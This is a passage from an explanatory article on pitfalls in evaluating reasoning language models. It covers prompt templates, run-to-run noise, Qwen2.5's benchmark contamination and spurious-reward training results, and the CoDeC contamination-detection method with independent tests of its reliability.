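The models tested were small open ones with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Some were "distilled" versions of R1, which DeepSeek made by training smaller models on R1's outputs. The models generally did best with the full prompt and worst with the bare question. Leaving out the template hurt instruction-tuned models most consistently. Without the template's markers, the input no longer looks like the conversations those models were trained on. Some base models react differently, which matters for the Qwen2.5 results in the next section.

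A comparison between zero-shot and few-shot prompts should use the same chat template for both. If an evaluator sends the zero-shot question as a chat message but the few-shot prompt as plain text, a lower few-shot score might come entirely from the missing template.

Limits on output length can cause similar confusion. DeepSeek let R1 write up to 32,768 tokens per answer in its evaluation. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower limits reduced accuracy by cutting solutions off before the answer. Under a tight limit, examples that shorten a model's reasoning could therefore appear to make the model more accurate only because more of its answers would be complete.

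Instructions to reason seem to matter less than they did in 2022, because they make little difference to a model that reasons without them. But models can still be sensitive to how a question is worded. *TEMPER* tested 12 open models on problems rewritten in emotional language. Even with worked exemplars in the prompt, the rewriting lowered accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 4.5 points and lowered scores in 35 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 59.6%.

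### How much of a difference is noise

Many tests of reasoning models use AIME, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth about 3.3 percentage points. The benchmark version of AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, has 40 problems, each worth 2.5 points.

Reasoning models also give different answers from one run to the next. DeepSeek let R1 choose words partly at random, ran each AIME problem 64 times and reported the average share of correct attempts. Always choosing the most probable next word could have avoided the variation between runs, but DeepSeek found that it led to repetitive text and to large differences between versions of the model during training.

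Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the variation by running nine models 20 times each with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The upper figure looks too high for a standard deviation. If a model's attempts at 30 problems are independent, random sampling can produce a standard deviation of at most about 9 points:

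```
square root of (0.5 x 0.5 / 30) = 0.091
```

The 15 points may instead be the gap between a model's best and worst runs, since a figure caption in the same paper describes variation of "upto 15%" on AIME 2024. The standard deviations on that test range from 0 to 8.9 points in the paper's main results. A single run is still a poor measure of a model. The smallest distilled version of R1 averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so it could easily score 24% or 33% on a given run.

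Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running tests this small at least ten times and reporting the standard deviation with the average. The standard deviation also helps in judging whether a change of prompt affects scores. Suppose an evaluator tests this distilled model with and without exemplars, and the standard deviation is 4.8 points for both prompts. The table shows how far apart the two averages would have to be for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

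| Runs with each prompt | Difference needed on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 points |
| 10 | 4.2 points |
| 64 | 1.7 points |

With one run per prompt, then, an apparent 10-point loss from exemplars could easily be noise. Extra runs reduce only the variation between attempts at the same problems. If the exemplars happen to suit a few of the 30 problems, running the test 64 times will measure that effect more precisely but won't show whether it is general. That requires more problems. MedQA has this advantage, since each question is worth less than a tenth of a point, and so does a program that can generate as many football matches as needed.

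Some variation remains even after averaging. When the researchers ran the same models on five computer clusters, one model's AIME 2024 results differed by up to 8 points. The distilled R1 model scored 26.6% with both evaluation programs, but another model scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. A comparison of two prompts should therefore use the same hardware and software for both.

Several published improvements disappeared under these stricter conditions. Open-RS added reinforcement learning to the smallest distilled R1 model, and its developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. In the new tests, its three versions averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, none significantly better than the original model's 28.7%.

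Other gains were real but didn't carry over to the following year's competition. LIMR, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with added reinforcement learning, averaged 30.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.7% for the base model. On AIME 2025, it averaged 7.8% and the base model 8.7%. Each average covers ten runs, so the 10-point gain on AIME 2024 is well beyond the noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues see this pattern as a sign of overfitting to the older test. The 2025 problems are harder, which could hide some improvement, but a model that was generally better at competition mathematics should have gained at least a little on both.

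## Qwen2.5 on MATH-500: contamination found without examples

LIMR's gain on AIME 2024, which disappeared on the 2025 problems, was one of several odd results involving Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning could raise these models' mathematics scores even with random rewards, while Meta's Llama models gained little or nothing from the same training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) considered that Qwen2.5 might be good enough at mathematics to benefit from almost any training, or that it might have seen the test problems. They checked the second explanation by prompting with only part of a question and no examples.

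### Completing an unfinished problem

The researchers gave each model the first 80%, 60% or 40% of a problem as plain text and let it continue. They counted how often the model reproduced the missing words exactly and how often its continuation contained the correct answer. Their main benchmark was MATH-500, the 500-question subset of MATH.

One prompt contained only the start of a MATH-500 problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which is about when 2^24 is a perfect nth power, in its original wording. It then worked through a solution and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question, about divisors, with five answer options, and chose 16. There is nothing about powers or the number 24 in the prompt, so Qwen2.5-7B is very unlikely to have guessed the rest.

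The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra training in mathematics. The May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench, a set of 100 problems, is newer than the model.

| Benchmark | Rest restored exactly from first 60% | Correct answer, full problem | Correct answer, first 60% | Correct answer, first 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 41.2% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 53.0% | 43.4% | 43.4% |
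| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 7.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

On AIME 2024, the model answered four of the 30 problems correctly whether it was given the whole text or less than half of it. On AIME 2025, it answered five correctly when given the whole text and none when given 60% or 40% of it.

Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Llama3.1-8B restored the rest for 3.8% of the problems and answered 2.4% correctly. The restoration rate is the more useful comparison, because this base model answered only 1.6% of the complete problems, so its score could hardly fall. Its instruction-tuned version answered 43.6% of the complete problems and 15.0% of the shortened ones. Some shortened problems must therefore be answerable by a lucky guess or by assuming a typical ending, unless Llama had seen some of them too. But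 Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three-quarters of its full score on the shortened problems, compared with about a third for the instruction-tuned Llama.

LiveMathBench is a similarly weak comparison, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only 7% of its complete problems. But the model also failed to restore the wording of any LiveMathBench problem, which is harder to explain without contamination. If old problems simply had more predictable wording than new ones, Llama should have restored more of MATH-500 too.

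The test is strong evidence that Qwen2.5's training data included many MATH-500 questions. It is weaker evidence that the model had memorised the answers, because a model that restores a question can then work out the answer. Wu and colleagues found coherent reasoning in many of the continuations, sometimes with Python code. They suggest, plausibly, that the training text included web pages with benchmark problems and detailed solutions, but they couldn't search that text.

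In the same test on the newer Qwen3 models, Qwen3-14B-Base restored 43.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60%, while the version with further training restored only 7.4%. The further training can't have removed the problems from the original training text, but it may have made the model forget some of the wording or made it less likely to continue an unfinished question. A chat model that restores few problems may therefore still have trained on the benchmark.

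### What a chat template does to a base model

Those results came from prompts without a chat template. When Wu and colleagues added Qwen's official template to the complete problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fell from 72.2% to 50.6% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 67.6% to 40.0%. The instruction-tuned versions' scores changed by less than 2 points.

The template also concealed much of the evidence of contamination. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each problem, its accuracy was 53.6% without the template and 20.2% with it. This is probably because the template marks the fragment as a finished user message, so the model tries to reply to it instead of completing it. An evaluator who ran the test only with the official template could have concluded that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was not much more likely to be contaminated than Llama.

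*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had already found that Qwen2.5 base models did best without a template. It compared four kinds of prompt, including one with four solved examples and one with the template DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. Scores were averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, one of which was MATH-500.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average |
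|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four exemplars | 50.4% | 19.7% | 61.6% | 23.8% |
| R1-Zero's template | 21.2% | 7.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen's chat template | 33.0% | 24.2% | 50.6% | 26.5% |
| Question alone | 61.8% | 33.1% | 69.0% | 38.2% |

On MATH-500, the larger model scored 7.4 points higher with the bare question than with four exemplars, and the smaller model scored 11.4 points higher. A base model that needs examples to establish the task and the format should do the opposite. The 0.0% score with R1-Zero's template can't reflect the model's mathematical ability, and probably means that its output contained no answer the scoring program could use.

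In a separate check, Liu and colleagues sent bare questions to several base models and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each output was an attempt to answer. It judged every output from the Qwen2.5 models to be an attempt. The Llama and DeepSeek base models answered more often when given a template, as one would expect of base models.

They hypothesize that Qwen2.5's pre-training data included questions followed directly by their answers. Qwen2.5-Math's developers had disclosed using question-and-answer data from chat models in pre-training. A bare question would then resemble the start of a pre-training document, and adding a template or exemplars would reduce the resemblance. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) offers a similar explanation, that synthetic pre-training data had already taught these base models to follow instructions.

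If this is right, Qwen2.5 has task contamination, whether or not it saw any test questions. That could partly explain why exemplars helped the Qwen2.5 models so little in Cheng and colleagues' study, though they helped Llama 3.1 8B just as little on GSM8K.

Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning with three of the prompt formats. The starting scores differed widely, but with suitable training questions all three versions reached an average of about 40%. With Qwen's template, training only on GSM8K's easy problems nearly doubled the average score on the harder benchmarks. They concluded that a template can destroy an ability that reinforcement learning then rebuilds, which makes the gain from training look larger than it is.

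### Rewards decided by a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported the most surprising results in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, but changed what earned a reward. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 with Qwen's default prompt.

| What earned a reward | Change on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
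| Correct answer | +29.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 points |
| Nothing (each attempt had a 50% chance) | +21.4 points |
| Any answer in a LaTeX box | +13.8 points |

Random rewards seldom helped Llama or OLMo models, and often made them worse.

The template accounts for much of the gain from random rewards, which raised the model's score by 21.4 points, from 49.4% to 70.8%. Without any reward training, the same model scored 72.2% in Wu and colleagues' test and 69.0% in Liu and colleagues' test when it received the question alone. Random rewards therefore helped about as much as removing the template would have. Correct rewards raised the score to 78.5%, 6 to 10 points above those two results, so they seem to have added something that a better prompt didn't.

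Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found the same problem when they reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. In most of them, the starting model's reported score was well below its score in Qwen's own releases or in standardised tests such as Hochlehnert and colleagues'. Some trained models scored lower than their starting models did when properly tested. The reviewers argued that a correct format, better answer extraction and few-shot prompts could have produced much of the improvement without any training. They acknowledged that comparing Qwen's own few-shot scores with zero-shot scores after training is not entirely fair. But training that is supposed to improve reasoning should at least raise scores more than adding a few examples to the prompt does.

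To test whether random rewards would work on problems that Qwen2.5 couldn't have seen, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in up to 20 steps. They called the resulting dataset RandomCalculation and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step ones.

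The answers often have many decimal places, so the model would almost never match one exactly. The reward for accuracy therefore depended on how close the model came:

```
reward = 1 - 0.5 x min(error, 1)
           - 0.5 x min(error / correct answer, 1)
```

If the correct answer is 200, an answer of 200.4 earns about 0.8 and an answer of 210 earns about 0.48.

With this reward, the model improved steadily on 300 held-out problems and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. The researchers attribute the small, irregular improvements on five-step problems to the model learning the answer format. These improvements faded on ten-step problems. When the researchers rewarded the model for wrong answers, its performance collapsed.

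They concluded that mathematical strength can't explain the MATH-500 gains, because the same strong model gained nothing from random rewards on the clean problems in RandomCalculation. However, those problems are pure arithmetic, with little choice of method, so random rewards might have failed there even if memorisation played no part in the MATH-500 gains. New word problems matched to MATH-500, as GSM1k's were to GSM8K, would have been a better control.

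### Recall or a familiar method

Shao and colleagues explain the gains differently. They argue that random rewards made the model use its best method, writing Python code, more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. (One of the paper's tables gives 35.0% instead of 28.0%, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to more than 90%.

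A random reward contains no information about the attempt, so its upward and downward effects on the model should cancel out on average. The researchers traced the improvement to clipping, a rule that limits how much training can change a token's probability in one round. In their experiments, the limit was 20% in either direction. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit has no effect. For a token with a probability of 0.02, the upper limit is 0.024. The rule therefore restricts rare tokens more than common ones, and the model drifts towards what it already tended to write. When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards brought no improvement on average, though individual runs varied a lot.

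Forcing each answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" also changed the model's method, without any training, and raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the scores of the Llama models and of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which were worse at reasoning with Python.

Code can't be the whole explanation, because training on wrong answers still raised the MATH-500 score as much as before when the researchers withheld rewards from answers with Python. Putting "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text before each question raised the untrained model's score to 68.8%, the highest of the five prompts in that comparison. The text contains no information about mathematics or answer formats. It may have helped simply because Qwen's default prompt suits this base model badly.

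Wu and colleagues accept that clipping played a role but think it reinforced memorised answers. They compared the model's outputs before and after training with random rewards, using a score from 0 to 1 for shared wording. The outputs scored 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on ten-step arithmetic. The model also gave high probabilities to the numbers in its MATH-500 answers from the start. Both findings fit memorisation, but a model that knows how to solve textbook problems could also be more consistent on them than on long random expressions.

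Some of Shao and colleagues' examples are hard to explain by simple recall. Asked to write 999 in base six, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a short program and gave the wrong answer, 4323 instead of 4343. Asked to convert 1000, it wrote a similar program and answered correctly. It had evidently learned a procedure for this type of question. When the same calculation appeared in a story, the model stopped using code, so its choice of method seems to depend on how closely the wording resembles the training data. That would suggest task contamination more than memorised test answers.

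The AIME results support the opposite conclusion. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but the gains from random and other flawed rewards mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. Noise could account for part of the difference, since each year has only 30 problems. The template could too, because removing it gains fewer points on a harder test. Wu and colleagues' detailed results give the following scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

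| Benchmark | With template | Without template | Without template, first 40% of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 48.8% | 68.5% | 31.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 11.5% | 18.3% | 14.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 3.5% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench | 5.8% | 9.5% | 3.1% |

Removing the template also improved scores on the two newer benchmarks, by about the same proportion as on the older ones. These gains are small in absolute terms, but they suggest that the template interferes with ordinary problem-solving as well as recall. On AIME 2024, however, the model achieved most of its score when shown less than half of each problem, so much of that score probably depends on memory.

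The two accounts are therefore compatible. Qwen2.5 almost certainly saw MATH-500 problems in training, and random rewards mostly undid the harm from an unsuitable prompt. It is unclear how much of the recovered score came from recalling particular problems and how much from applying a practised method.

Later studies have not settled this. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation explanation and identifies layers of the network that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it treats every question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes much of what the paper sets out to explain. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too, which contamination of the Qwen2.5-Math models can't explain. They also dispute the clipping account, arguing that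 clipping makes a model's output more predictable but can't improve it directly. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that flawed rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, though not on others.

Shao and colleagues revised *Spurious Rewards* in February 2026. In the new abstract, they warn that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models may "not reflect genuine capability improvements". In the paper's summary for ICML, a machine-learning conference, they recommend testing several model families and including random or otherwise flawed rewards as a control. Such a control would catch gains from a badly chosen prompt as well as gains from memory.

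### How many copies of a test set it takes

Nobody outside Alibaba knows how often MATH problems appeared in Qwen2.5's training text. To study the effect of repetition, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the full MATH test set, including the solutions. Their models had to write out solutions, whereas most earlier experiments of this kind used multiple-choice or classification tasks, in which the model only has to choose the right option.

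Models that saw up to about ten copies of the problems scored close to zero, like those trained on clean text. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly the maximum. The improvement was pure recall, because when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, no model solved more than 0.04% of them, however many copies it had seen. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could handle a changed number in the base-six problem, so it could clearly do more than recall.

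The figure of 100 copies doesn't transfer directly to large models. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies make up roughly 2% of the largest model's training text, but would make up only about 0.014% of a trillion-token corpus. However, larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and the largest in the study was about a twentieth the size of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Later training can weaken the effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained on up to 16 times as much text, adding only new text, the uncontaminated models got better at predicting the test solutions and the heavily contaminated ones got worse. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training set similarly helped models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test set, but made the test solutions less probable for models that had seen more. The fine-tuned models usually improved on problems with changed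 numbers, so the contaminated ones were learning something general while forgetting what they had memorised. This forgetting could be one reason Qwen3-14B restored so many fewer problems than its base version.

Scores also depended on temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At zero, it always picks the most probable one. Scores were stable up to about 0.56. Raising the temperature to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. One unlikely word can make a model depart from a solution it is reciting, and a longer solution gives more chances for this to happen. In the largest model, after 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% on solutions of around 400.

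Qwen2.5-Math-7B shows a milder version of this in Wu and colleagues' results. When the model sampled randomly at a temperature of 0.7 instead of always choosing the most probable word, its MATH-500 score on complete problems fell from 72.2% to 68.5%, a relative loss of about 5%. When it was given only the first 40% of each problem, its score fell from 41.2% to 31.0%, a relative loss of about 25%. Comparing a model's scores at low and high temperatures might therefore help expose memorised answers, although randomness also causes ordinary mistakes.

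Schaeffer and colleagues found that even a single copy of the test set, which barely changed the scores, made the official solutions more probable than they estimate any amount of training on clean text would. That estimate extends a curve fitted to very small models, so the exact comparison is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that exposure can affect a model's probabilities long before it affects the model's answers. CoDeC, the method in the next section, uses these probabilities to detect contamination.

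## CoDeC: using examples to detect contamination

A model may assign high probability to a text because it trained on that text, or because the text is easy to predict. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) try to distinguish these cases in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*. Their method, Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC), measures the probability a model assigns to a benchmark item on its own, then with another item from the same benchmark placed before it. If the model hasn't trained on the benchmark, the extra item usually makes the next one easier to predict, so a drop in probability is a possible sign that it has. NVIDIA, where the researchers worked, now includes CoDeC in its evaluation software, with ready-made checks for benchmarks such as AIME 2024.

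### Calculating the score

The model doesn't write an answer at any point. A program gives it existing text and records the probability of each token, in four steps:

1. Compute the average log-probability of the item's tokens when the model sees the item alone.
2. Put one or more other items, chosen at random from the same dataset, before the item and compute the average again for the original item's tokens.
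3. Subtract the first average from the second.
4. Repeat this for every item, and report the share of items for which the difference is negative.

For a dataset of N items, the formula is:

```
change(x) = logprob(x after other items) - logprob(x alone)

CoDeC score = (number of items with change(x) < 0) / N
```

The table gives invented results for a dataset of five items.

| Item | Log-probability alone | After another item | Change |
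|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.10 | −1.85 | +0.25 |
| 2 | −1.90 | −1.95 | −0.05 |
| 3 | −2.40 | −2.00 | +0.40 |
| 4 | −1.60 | −1.72 | −0.12 |
| 5 | −2.20 | −2.05 | +0.15 |

The change is negative for two of the five items, so the score is 40%. The average log-probability rose by 0.13, but the score depends only on the sign of each change, so a large rise on one item doesn't cancel a small fall on another.

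The researchers added a single item in most experiments and averaged each change over five random choices of that item. They skipped the first ten tokens of the original item because the switch from one text to another can distort their probabilities. The added items don't need solutions. For benchmarks, they recommend using only text that is likely to have appeared in training, such as the questions, because unfamiliar labels like "Answer:" can lower the score even for a dataset the model has seen.

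### Why an extra item might help or hurt

Zawalski and colleagues compare the model to a mathematician at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone who has never seen an Olympiad problem could learn a lot from one about the usual style and unstated assumptions, but someone who has solved all the past problems would learn little.

Pythia 1.4B, an open model, showed this pattern. It was trained on the Pile, a public text collection that doesn't include GSM8K. Most words of a GSM8K problem about boys and girls in a class became more probable after a problem with a similar structure about tickets to a ball game. The Pile does include scientific abstracts, and nearly every word of one physics abstract became less probable after another.

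Familiarity explains why an added example might not help, but CoDeC counts the items for which it lowers the model's confidence. The researchers attribute this drop to the added text interfering with memorised sequences of words. To look for a mechanism, they fine-tuned a small Pythia model on GSM8K and compared its attention on three problems before and after. After fine-tuning, the model's attention was concentrated on a few words in the current problem, with almost none on the added text. Three problems are little evidence, and if the model ignores the added text, its confidence should barely change in either direction. The researchers think the small remaining influence is enough to lower confidence.

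They also argue that adding an example works like a small amount of fine-tuning. On datasets the model hadn't seen, its confidence rose both when they added more items to the prompt and when they fine-tuned it on the dataset. On datasets from its training data, confidence fell at first in both cases. With a learning rate (the size of each training update) of about 0.00003, the curves for prompting and fine-tuning nearly overlapped.

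The researchers interpret the early fall as overfitting, meaning that the model's weights fit the familiar text so closely that even a small change makes its predictions worse. The similar curves are good evidence that examples and fine-tuning affect confidence in similar ways, but weaker evidence for the overfitting explanation, which the researchers inferred from the curves.

### Seen and unseen datasets

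To validate the method, Zawalski and colleagues tested it on 13 models whose training data is public. For each model, they collected datasets that were in its training data, such as Wikipedia and GitHub, and others that were not. The unseen datasets included newer benchmarks, recently added Project Gutenberg books, news articles and private documents such as a meeting transcript.

They measured the separation between the two groups with AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen seen dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two seen datasets score 95% and 70%, and three unseen ones score 75%, 20% and 10%. The seen dataset scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 83%. Random scores give about 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

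| Method | What it measures | AUC, OLMo 7B | AUC, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoDeC | Share of items that become less probable after another item | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Loss | How improbable the text is | 65.6% | 75.7% |
| Min-K% | Probability of the least probable tokens only | 72.7% | 78.5% |
| Zlib ratio | Loss relative to how far a compression program shrinks the text | 78.1% | 89.6% |

The seen and unseen datasets behind the 99.9% AUC differed in more than whether the model had trained on them. Most of the seen datasets were parts of large web collections, while many of the unseen ones were benchmarks. For the two OLMo models, for instance, the seen group included Reddit posts and web pages, and the unseen group included AIME problems. A method that only distinguished broad web text from benchmark questions would also do well on this test.

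Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024) warned about differences of this kind in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* They reviewed 50 papers on contamination detection and tested several common assumptions. They found that methods based on the probability of individual texts could do about as badly as guessing on pre-training data, and could easily fail when the seen and unseen texts came from different distributions.

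Zawalski and colleagues considered one such difference, the variety of texts within a dataset. In a varied dataset, the added item may be unrelated to the next one and could act as noise, lowering its probability. They found some correlation between variety and the CoDeC score, but not enough to explain the results. Narrow parts of the training data, such as Wikipedia articles about music, also scored high.

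### Scores during training and fine-tuning

Measuring the same dataset before and after training controls for differences between datasets. The developers of OLMo 7B published copies of the model from different stages of training, so the researchers could track its scores. Before training, every dataset scored about 50%, because the added text changed the probabilities at random. By 1,000 steps, most scores had dropped sharply as the model learned to use the added text. Scores for the training datasets then rose steeply and had nearly settled by step 10,000, about 2% of the way through training.

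In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia, GPT-Neo, OLMo and Qwen3 models on one dataset at a time. The CoDeC score for that dataset rose above 90% in every case, including for datasets the model hadn't seen before fine-tuning. This is stronger evidence that exposure itself raises the score than the AUC is. Fine-tuning on a single dataset is much more concentrated than ordinary pre-training, but scores also rose when the researchers mixed benchmark questions with text from the Pile.

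They then fine-tuned Pythia on part of MMLU to see which other scores would rise. MMLU questions that the model hadn't seen also scored high, even when the researchers kept only a quarter of each question. Scores rose slightly on other question-answering benchmarks and not at all on Gutenberg books. Training on reworded MMLU questions raised the score for the originals too.

CoDeC can detect reworded copies that a search for matching words would miss. But a high score can come from either test-set contamination or task contamination, because unseen questions of a familiar type also score high. Zawalski and colleagues warn on their project page that a high score doesn't necessarily mean inflated accuracy, since a model may know the format of the questions without having seen the answers.

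For models with undisclosed training data, the researchers compared mathematics competition problems from before and after each model's cutoff. Median scores were 5 to 15 points lower on the newer problems for six models from three families. This is consistent with the models having seen the older problems in training, but the drop is small compared with the variation among unseen datasets, whose scores ranged from 0% to about 60%.

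### An independent test on separate splits

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested whether CoDeC could identify which part of a dataset a model had trained on. They first tested Pythia models on training text and held-out text from each of four parts of the Pile. Both kinds scored high. On web text from Common Crawl, the training text scored 86% to 88% and the held-out text 84% to 86%.

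Disrupted memorisation is a poor explanation for the held-out scores, because the models had never trained on those texts. The models may have learned this kind of writing so well that another example added nothing useful and acted as a distraction. Whatever the reason, the result suggests that the 99.9% AUC reflects familiarity with a type of text more than exposure to particular items.

The researchers also tested instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models, whose later training included GSM8K's training set but not its test set. They used the original paper's thresholds, under which a score above 80% indicates contamination, one below 60% indicates none, and anything between is inconclusive.

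| Model | GSM8K training set (seen) | GSM8K test set (unseen) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 86% | above 80% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 56% | above 80% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 17% | 60% to 80% |

For the two larger models, the unseen test set scored higher than the training set. The training set was the only part of GSM8K that the 13B model had trained on, yet its score of 17% would have suggested that the model had not seen it.

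Zarzecki and colleagues also tested medical and Polish-language models. Across three detection methods, 201 of 335 results were correct. CoDeC was correct in 71 of 144 cases in their detailed tables, where an inconclusive score counts as incorrect. Another method, LLM Dataset Inference, was correct in 105 of 144, but it compares the suspect dataset with similar data that the model definitely hasn't seen, which an outside evaluator may not have.

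The test is harder than the task CoDeC was designed for. Its creators state that a high score does not prove strict membership in the training data, and Zarzecki and colleagues did find that pre-training sources scored highest on average in OLMo 2, followed by later training data and then benchmarks used only for evaluation. They recommend comparing many models on the same dataset to find outliers. That could help an evaluator decide which models to investigate, but readers of a benchmark score usually want to know about the test set specifically.

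### Recent models and benchmarks

Zawalski and colleagues applied CoDeC to more than 40 models in their paper, and the project page now covers more than 60. Most models in the paper scored well below 80% on most benchmarks. The outliers below come from the project page. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

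| Model | HLE | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 88% | 87% | 76% | 21% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 87% | 81% | 50% | 27% |
| GLM-4.6 | 84% | 71% | 45% | 59% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 58% | 42% | 38% | 86% |

Phi-4-reasoning-plus stands out on AIME 2024, where Llama-4-Scout scored only 21%. This suggests the Phi model trained on those problems or on many similar ones. The HLE scores are harder to interpret. HLE came out in January 2025, after the August 2024 cutoff that Meta gives for Scout's pre-training data. Scout could have seen the questions in later training, but HLE also covers many unrelated subjects, and that variety can raise CoDeC scores even if a model never saw the questions.

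GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored above 99% on every dataset. Zawalski and colleagues don't regard this as evidence of contamination. They found that the model was so strongly tuned for chat and reasoning that it tended to end the text and start a reply. Its confidence fell even when the added text was identical to the item. Other chat-tuned models might have a milder form of the same problem, which would be harder to notice.

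The Qwen2.5 results can be checked against disclosed training data. According to the project page, Alibaba deliberately included GSM8K's training set but removed questions that overlapped with the test set. The paper's appendix gives these scores for the base models.

| Model | GSM8K training set | GSM8K test set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 16% |
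| Qwen2.5-72B | 45% | 11% |

Zawalski and colleagues take the difference between the two sets as confirmation that the filtering worked. The difference is consistent with that, but hard to reconcile with their MMLU experiment, in which training on some questions also raised the score for unseen ones. Repetition might explain the difference. If Qwen2.5 was trained on the GSM8K training problems many times, it could have memorised them individually while still benefiting from examples in the prompt on the test set. The researchers don't report testing this.

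The scores for the training set also fall as the models get larger, as they did for OLMo 2. The researchers attribute this to larger models relying less on memorisation and more on general knowledge. But if all the Qwen2.5 models trained on these problems, the largest one's score of 45% is a missed detection under the paper's thresholds. Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models gained more from the same number of copies of a test set, so a low CoDeC score for a large model is weak evidence that it hasn't memorised a benchmark.

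### Partial leaks and other limits

Fixed thresholds can also miss a leak that affects only some of the questions. Suppose confidence falls on 20% of unseen items and 95% of seen ones, and a tenth of a benchmark has leaked. If the two kinds of item don't affect each other, the expected score is:

```
0.9 x 20% + 0.1 x 95% = 27.5%
```

That is far below 60%, so an evaluator who used the thresholds alone would find no contamination. A comparison with the 20% expected for clean items would be more sensitive. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the smallest leak that such a comparison can find with a 5% rate of false alarms and an 80% chance of success:

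```
smallest detectable share = 2.486 / (e x square root of m)
```

Here m is the number of items, and e is the average difference between seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation among unseen items. With the rates above, e is (0.95 − 0.20) / 0.4, or about 1.9. A leak of about 6% could then be detected in a benchmark with 500 items, but in one with 30 items, such as AIME, the leak would have to be about 24%. If confidence fell on only 30% of seen items, e would be 0.25, and the leak would have to be about 44% even in the 500-item benchmark.

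Shihab and colleagues found that sample sizes calculated this way often gave less power than intended when the samples were small, so these figures are only a rough guide. The calculation also requires a reliable rate for clean items, which is hard to get for a model with secret training data. They recommend reporting how large a leak would have to be for the test to find it, because a negative result may mean that the benchmark is clean or that the test is weak.

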